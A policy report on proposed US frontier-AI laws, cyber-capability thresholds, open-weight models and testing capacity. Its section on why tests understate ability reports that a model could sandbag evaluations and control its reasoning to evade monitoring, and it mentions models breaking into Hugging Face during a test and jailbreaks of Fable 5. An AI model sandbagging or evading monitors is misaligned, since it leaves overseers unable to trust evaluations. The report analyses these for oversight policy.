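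Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson are still the most powerful opponents of rules, which they oppose partly because of competition with China. Trump has also questioned why the leaders of any industry would ask for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser David Sacks treated the voluntary White House Accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety without a law.

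Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". He wants strong regulation in democracies and limits on chip exports to slow China. He would accept a complete pause in advanced AI development only if other countries could verify it and China took part. OpenAI's Chen said he hoped the company's disclosures would help shape "shared standards and regulations", although OpenAI's president had helped fund the main group campaigning against state AI laws.

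The simple answer to Trump's question is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, while a law slows everyone. Companies may also want protection from a patchwork of state laws, or from blame after the next incident. Large developers can afford audits and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, so some rules would help them. Their warnings may still be true, but these motives are a good reason for Congress to write the rules itself instead of adopting a company's draft.

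Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will act against the industry. He objected to Amodei's promise to campaign for strong rules, arguing that technology executives write the laws meant to control them and fund the campaigns of the politicians who pass those laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. The industry's campaign groups did poorly in November, which suggests that members can defy them and still win re-election, but the companies now fund both sides of the debate over regulation.

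## What would the bills before Congress do?

Three federal bills would give the government power to block the release of a dangerous frontier model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies, while the FRONTIER Act would rely on private testers. All three would let states keep stronger laws. None has passed either chamber, and any that have not become law will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

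### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that news of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the draft, according to LawAI, a legal think tank.

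The draft was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties and injunctions. The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2029, about ten times the center's reported budget.

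Developers of the most powerful models would also have needed an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private testing body. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter's op-ed in the Washington Examiner, compared the organization's work to a crash test. CAISI would have set the acceptable level of risk with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court.

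The draft's three-year ban on state laws about model development drew most of the opposition. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and LawAI argued that the ban made it worse than no bill. On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that officials could change by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). An outside auditor would certify that a large developer was following its own published framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside verifier would also assess whether the framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. That assessment goes further than the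 Illinois law, which doesn't require auditors to judge a framework's quality.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have licensed the verifiers and received incident reports. The definition of a reportable incident was broader than California's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists "loss of control" as a separate category, with no mention of death or injury. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. State attorneys general could have asked for the reports too.

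The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one used only by the developer's own staff, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. The bill would block new state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in comments published by Capitol Releases. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

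Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision no longer preempts stronger state laws. The new version keeps the independent verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three main bills. Obernolte has not signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking.

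### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test frontier models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

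Testing before internal deployment would cover models that a company does not release, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out. One such model was the prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. Even the SAFE draft might not have prevented that break-in, which happened during a test. But on-site evaluators could have seen the warning signs in May and June and would have had no commercial reason to let the tests continue.

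The sponsors also want civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They promise companies due process. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules, and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

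The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would settle much of the question that the class action against OpenAI raised. It would probably do less for the victims of a criminal who used a model to attack them, because the user would have intended the attack.

The most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

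### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a package of AI safety bills. It would create a full licensing system in which developers of advanced models need approval before releasing them. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, as under the FRONTIER Act, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

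In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and that the law should require them at every company.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison is fair for June and July, but the Act would make it illegal to release a model without approval, and Congress rather than a secret document would define the process.

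Licensing also keeps an unapproved model off the market when the regulator is short of staff or cannot decide. Under a law that only lets officials block releases, the model could be released during the same delay. This is the most important difference between the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, and it explains why safety advocates and developers disagree so strongly about licensing.

### Seven proposals compared

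Four other proposals help show the range of options. Some are no longer active, but their ideas may return in the new Congress.

| Proposal and status | Models covered | Who would test | What could stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House; revised version) | Frontier models | Independent verifiers | Government order against a dangerous model | Stronger laws stay |
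| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | Frontier models, including those used internally | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from Commerce | Stronger laws stay |
| MONITOR Act (introduced in the Senate) | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Lack of approval | Stronger laws stay |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (introduced in the Senate) | Models above a set amount of computation | Energy Department | Failure to submit the model for testing | Not addressed |
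| Great American AI Act (June draft, since reworked) | Frontier models, with the main duties on large developers | Licensed verifiers | Court action by a state or federal attorney general | Three-year ban on laws about model development |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September, no public text) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Government decision, open to challenge in federal court | Overridden |
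| Anthropic's draft (October, under revision) | Frontier models | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Proof in court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act after the summer's break-ins. The bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing program before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure facilities and scientists with clearances.

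The same bill would require officials to use the program's test results to write a plan for permanent oversight, including certification and licensing, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Testing first makes sense because officials would have evidence before they wrote detailed standards. But Congress has not yet passed this bill, and it would then have to pass another to create a full licensing system.

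The draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have let the government block certain unsafe models. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, so it is unclear whether the draft would have covered a model whose only dangerous capability was hacking.

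#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's bill became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

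Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have required officials to prove their case in court, but it would not have required evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates reacted badly to the bill, and one account described them as "viscerally angry". Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

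Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This would be true if courts read the new law as the only way to block a model. Commerce did not have to prove anything to a judge before it sent the June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the jailbreak that prompted it would almost certainly not have met Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic might reasonably answer that the threshold is meant to exclude cases like June's, where the evidence was weak. But a threshold that prevents another mistaken shutdown could also prevent a justified one, because proof that harm is imminent may emerge only after a model is in use.

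#### Narrower bills, and a ban

The AI Incident Reporting Act, by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Secretary of Commerce designate certain models and require their developers to report incidents. It would not give officials a way to stop a release.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a bipartisan bill led by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would require companies to have a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would not work for a model whose weights are already public.

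The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. Its supporters present it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is far stricter than the others. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

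### One model under three bills

Suppose Congress passes one of the three main bills and the president signs it on March 1, 2027. On June 1, a large developer finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write working exploits without help. The developer believes its filters will stop most misuse and plans to release the model to the public on June 15.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifiers would probably not be ready. The July version gave Commerce 180 days to write the rules for licensing them. If the revised version has the same timetable, those rules would be due on August 28. Officials could still block the model if they knew how dangerous it was, but they might have to learn this from CAISI's voluntary tests, because the July version did not count a dangerous test result as a reportable incident.

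Under the SAFE draft, most of the new duties would not start for 18 months, so the government evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. But the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power would begin almost immediately. If officials learned of the model in the first week of June, they could halt it before June 15. They would have to show that the danger was serious and immediate, and the company would reply that its filters kept the danger from being either serious or immediate.

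The MONITOR Act would automatically block the model's release if its licensing system were already running, because the company would need approval first. But three months is very little time to set up a regulator, choose verifiers and write the criteria for approval. If the system were not ready, the company could release the model unless the law barred releases in the meantime, and such a ban would hold up every new model for months, including harmless ones.

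Now suppose that the company finishes the model in late 2028 instead, when all the main provisions should be in force:

- Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test the model before employees could use it in their ordinary work. They could find the problem weeks or months before the planned release, and the model would have to meet federal standards.
- Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval after an independent evaluation. The latest point at which the government could stop the model would be the release date, but officials would not need to act quickly.
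- Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier might warn the government about the model or about weaknesses in the company's safety plan. Commerce would then have to issue an order before June 15, or whatever the new release date was.

Once fully in force, the SAFE draft could therefore stop this model earliest. In the first 18 months, stopping the model would depend on officials noticing the danger and using an emergency power, much as they did with Anthropic in June 2026. The company could at least cite a statute if it thought the order was wrong.

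The company could probably challenge any of these decisions in court. Unless Congress provided otherwise, judges could set aside an order that was arbitrary or exceeded the agency's powers, but a lawsuit would not necessarily suspend the order. The export control law, by contrast, mostly prevents this kind of court review.

For this model, a sensible order would delay the public release but allow a limited one to defenders, like Project Glasswing, rather than simply approve or block release. It would also require the developer to protect the weights, since blocking a release doesn't prevent theft.

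### Objections and replies

#### Delay

The industry's objection to the 90-day review in the draft executive order applies to these bills too. It applies most strongly to the MONITOR Act, because a slow regulator would hold up every covered release. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act answer that Commerce would intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Maloy defends the SAFE AI Act differently, arguing that companies building the most powerful systems should show "they've done their homework" before wide use.

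A deadline for the regulator would help, but Congress would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raised this problem about a framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which would let a release go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. Automatic approval would reward a company for submitting a complicated model to an understaffed office, while automatic rejection would be unfair to a company that had cooperated. A short extension that officials had to justify in writing would be a reasonable compromise.

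#### Control by large companies

Compliance costs could favor large developers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors responded by putting the heaviest duties on the companies that spend the most on AI, which is a convincing answer where start-ups are concerned. One supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, said this would let smaller innovators build new technologies instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

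It does not address a second worry, that the big companies will write the standards themselves. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. The SAFE draft meets these demands best. The revised FRONTIER Act meets two of them, but it sets no binding safety standards, which leaves developers and verifiers with much more influence over what counts as safe.

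#### Weak evaluators

All three bills would require many more skilled testers than CAISI has now. Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation publication, argues that private verifiers have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that competition will improve their work. But competition can lead verifiers to please their customers, particularly if developers choose and pay them. Federal licensing would reduce this risk only if Commerce had enough experts to notice lenient verifiers and was willing to revoke their licenses.

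The SAFE draft avoids the conflict of interest by using government staff, but it would be the hardest to carry out. The government would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire, and place some of them at every frontier developer. The June draft's authorization of $100 million a year for CAISI would be a good start, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

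#### Open weights

Developers cannot recall open weights, so any of the three bills would have to work before publication. This makes a careful review more valuable for open models than for closed ones, but also more burdensome. The regulator would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so an open model could fail a review that a closed model with the same abilities would pass.

Liability could be an even bigger deterrent. Under the SAFE draft, a developer might have to pay for the unintended actions of copies of its model that strangers had modified and that it could not monitor. If the final text does not limit this, large American companies may stop publishing the weights of their best models, while Chinese developers continue. Small open-source projects fall below the thresholds for frontier models, which protects most of the open-source community but not the researchers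 and start-ups that build on large companies' open models. Congress could reduce the harm by making developers liable only for dangers they should have found before publication.

#### The 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but call its delay its biggest problem. Their concern is justified because models' hacking abilities can improve quickly. Eighteen months before Anthropic announced Mythos, no model could complete the expert-level British hacking exercises that Mythos usually completed.

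The early emergency power partly addresses this objection. Commerce would need some time to write standards and hire evaluators, but the July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days for its main rules, and the White House finished its voluntary framework in two months. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the companies that already let CAISI test their models. It could also require incident reports from the first day, since a company can report that its model has hacked a hospital without waiting for a federal safety standard.

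### What passage would need

A law seemed closer in early September than it does now. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda and its Commerce Committee in January, so their draft with Klobuchar will matter less unless Democrats take it up.

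The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still collecting comments and have not introduced it. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only a month before the end of the session. The sponsors of all three will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress.

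Democratic control should make it easier to win committee votes. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, but their lead has not joined the version that does not preempt state laws. Trahan may have to choose between keeping the support she gained by dropping preemption and winning back the support she lost.

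Trump would then have to sign the bill, unless both chambers overrode his veto. He has opposed new AI rules, but he might accept a law that kept most decisions in the Commerce Department, which he controls, especially after another serious incident. The MONITOR Act would fit that description well, since it would give his administration a clear legal basis for the approvals, which the administration says are not mandatory.

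## How could a rule identify dangerous cyber capabilities?

A rule can select models by the computation used to train them, by their developers' revenue, or by their results on hacking tests. Only tests measure hacking ability directly, but they can take months to build and may miss part of what a model can do. The most workable rule would probably use computation to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which ones need restrictions. Any such rule would give defenders only limited time, because by recent estimates open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, reach the hacking ability of the leading closed models about four to seven months later.

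### Computation, revenue or measured capability

The state laws draw their line at 10^26 operations. Engineers usually estimate a model's training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters it uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them at a time, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). If DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Yet on short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released five months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

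Suppose another developer trains a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, on 20 trillion tokens of mostly conversation and translated text. Training would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the state laws would cover this model even if it could not write a working exploit. A threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's model would also cover many more harmless ones.

Training computation also leaves out what users spend on running a model, which can partly make up for weaker training.

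Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a testing team, but not what its models can do. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that grows quickly could release several strong models before its higher revenue counts. Exempting small companies makes sense for routine paperwork but less sense for hacking tests, since a ransomware attack does a hospital the same harm whether the model came from a start-up or a large company.

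A capability threshold applies to models based on how dangerous they are, regardless of the size of the model or the company. Its main drawback is that the developer learns the result only after paying for the training. The developer knows the amount of computation in advance, so it is a reasonable basis for requiring a test, but a poor one for restricting a model. Congress could also require the test for smaller models that do unusually well on a short screening test, which would probably have covered DeepSeek V4 Pro if an American company had built it.

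### What each kind of test supports

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenge | Solve one exercise, such as breaking weak encryption | The model has a particular skill | Whether it can combine skills in a long attack |
| Simulated network | Cross many machines to reach a goal | It can plan and carry out a whole attack | Whether it could beat people who are watching for it |
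| Real software | Find or exploit flaws in programs that people use | Its skills work outside exercises | Whether it could reach a vulnerable machine unnoticed |

Isolated challenges are cheap to run and easy to repeat. AISI compares old and new models on 70 of them, from tasks that a data analyst might manage to eight that usually require a decade of security experience. But these tasks did not show how unusual Claude Mythos Preview was. It solved more than 85 percent of the second-easiest group, and several other leading models scored similarly, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* Its lead was much clearer in AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

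Tests on real software are closer to what officials worry about, but their average scores can be misleading. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and full credit for getting it to run an attacker's code. In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never got the program to run an attacker's code. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A threshold based on the average score would treat several crashed browsers as equal to one hijacked browser, so a rule should specify which outcome counts as dangerous.

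Benchmarks also go out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog. The model's training data may have included information about the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, a government that relied on such a benchmark would have to replace the flaws regularly.

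AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, on December 1. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier simulations, did not plant a route for the model to find. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every time.

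Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a well-built network from a foothold inside it, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. It does not show whether they could hide from human defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reassuring on that point. In the security company's isolated exercises, GPT-6 Astra solved all of those on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent of those on evading detection, almost the same as the older model.

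The two evaluations also show that a threshold's wording can determine whether a model meets it. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes any model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at that level, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true because the testers had different targets. If a statute used the word "hardened" without defining it, a developer and a regulator could each cite a competent test and reach opposite conclusions.

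### Why a test can understate a model's ability

A model may fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough to make it succeed. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168, so even a small criminal group could afford to keep trying. A model's failure should therefore count as evidence of safety only up to the budget the testers used, and a rule should require them to state that budget.

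Safeguards can distort the results too. When outsiders tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, its filters blocked flagged questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, testers had to search the logs to learn whether Fable 5 or its stand-in, Claude Opus 4.8, had replied. A low hacking score from such a test mostly reflects the filters. Regulators need separate tests to measure how capable the model is without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold.

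Some models may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if they recognize a test and have a reason to look weak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected, and that it controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring in these experiments, so the results do not show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. But they make a poor test result harder to trust, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to detect sandbagging. Testers can partly guard against this by checking whether the model also struggles with similar code in its everyday work.

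A test result that was accurate at first can later understate a model's capabilities. When a newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed the first one in the spring, AISI noted that such jumps do not always require a new model release. Outsiders can also make a model more capable by building software that helps it plan, use hacking tools and retry. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers have recently adopted such software built for security testing. A rule that tested each model only once would miss both kinds of change. Repeating the tests after major updates, and perhaps every few months, would catch more of them, though a developer can act on a bad result only if it still controls the weights.

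### Absolute capability and added risk

A model's absolute capability is what it can do, while its added risk is how much it helps an attacker who can already use other models. Anthropic relied on this distinction in June, when it compared the jailbroken Fable 5 with weaker models. Skeptics of the Mythos launch had made a similar argument, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

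Added risk is usually the better guide to whether blocking a release would help. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a block mainly hurts defenders. Anthropic partly followed this principle in designing Fable 5's filters, which are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, while allowing many of the simpler searches that programmers need.

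But a rule based only on added risk could let danger build up. If each new model made attackers 10 percent more effective than the last, no single release would look alarming, yet after ten releases attackers would be about 2.6 times as effective. The least careful developer would also set the standard for everyone, because once it released a dangerous model, every competitor could say that its own model added no risk.

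The result of a test also depends on what is compared. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. A test for new abilities alone would have found no added risk, even though the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. It would be sensible to use absolute capability to decide which developers must protect their weights, monitor use and report incidents, and to consider added risk, including attackers' savings in cost and time, before blocking a release.

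### Grading a failure of safeguards

Developers and officials had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was when Commerce acted against Fable 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker models.
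- Breadth: how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Anthropic then published a draft scale that adds up the scores and assigns a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example if the jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

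Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, since every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the June jailbreak would have been CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right.

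The grade therefore depends almost entirely on the capability score, and a developer that grades its own failures has an incentive to find a weaker model that can do the same thing. CAISI or another outside body could quickly check the score by giving the same task to several other models. The draft also does not say what a government should do at each level. A law could, for instance, require a report to officials at CJS-2 and allow an emergency suspension only at CJS-4, or at CJS-3 if the developer has no quick fix. Under such a law, officials would have had to publish a grade in June, or at least give one to Anthropic, which would then have had a specific finding to dispute.

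### Open weights and Chinese models

Researchers have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. In July, AISI put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure based on a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. In the spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months, but it measured general ability across five fields. The estimates are fairly close, considering that each used different tests.

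The most important new result came on December 8, when AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation. Commerce had restricted Mythos 5 in June to keep it from foreign military intelligence, but by the end of November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models, so they remain ahead, but no government now controls the abilities that caused the June shutdown.

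Open models come with little protection against misuse. AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, the earlier version, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Some open models are also very cheap to run. At the prices AISI used, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get nearly as far. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the fall in attackers' costs partly to "cheap, capable open models".

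An American release rule does not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, but a delay of four to seven months still has some value if defenders use it. Some opponents disagree and conclude that the rule would only handicap American companies. Defenders did not use the first weeks of Mythos well, since most of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in late May. A release rule would therefore achieve more if Congress also paid people to write and install patches. It would achieve little against criminals who exploit old weaknesses, because the models they need are already public.

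### Internal use before release

A rule that applies only at release would not cover a developer's internal use of a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and monitored everything the model did. A law could require similar steps before employees use a covered model for ordinary work.

Even that trigger might come too late for some dangers, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Developers should therefore have to isolate a model starting with its first serious test. The requirement to prove that it is safe enough for wider use can come later.

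### Thirty days, and the staff to use them

Thirty days is long enough to run existing hacking tests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13, shortly before OpenAI released it. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours for Zero Energy, which could be run many times in a month.

Building a good test takes much longer than running one. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it as soon as AISI used it. An evaluator may need only a week if it has the next test ready, but it will miss the deadline if it starts designing one when a model arrives. If a rule allowed extensions, they would be most useful for testing whether the model's safeguards can be bypassed, because that work is less predictable.

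If five developers each released a new frontier model every ten weeks, there would be 26 reviews a year. If each review lasted 30 days, about two would be under way at any time, which a well-staffed office could manage. Khan argues that with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But she also warns that if developers may release their models when time runs out, a deadline restrains them only to the extent that CAISI can finish its work.

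CAISI does not appear to have the resources. Its budget is $10 million a year according to ABC News. IFP, a think tank, puts it at $15 million and considers even that too small for the center's tasks. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that an adequate center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. That estimate includes secure computing facilities and work on other catastrophic risks, so hacking tests alone would cost less. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

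The center has also lost leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News found in November that the center still had no permanent director. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which cited The Information.

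The staffing changes also raise doubts about the center's independence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Independence matters more for a capability threshold than for one based on computation. Any engineer with the training figures can check whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations, but companies and the public have to trust whoever runs a secret hacking test. If the testers answer to the same officials who negotiate with the developers, a company will have reason to suspect that politics influenced its own bad result or a competitor's good one.

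## Can companies' own decisions take the place of regulation?

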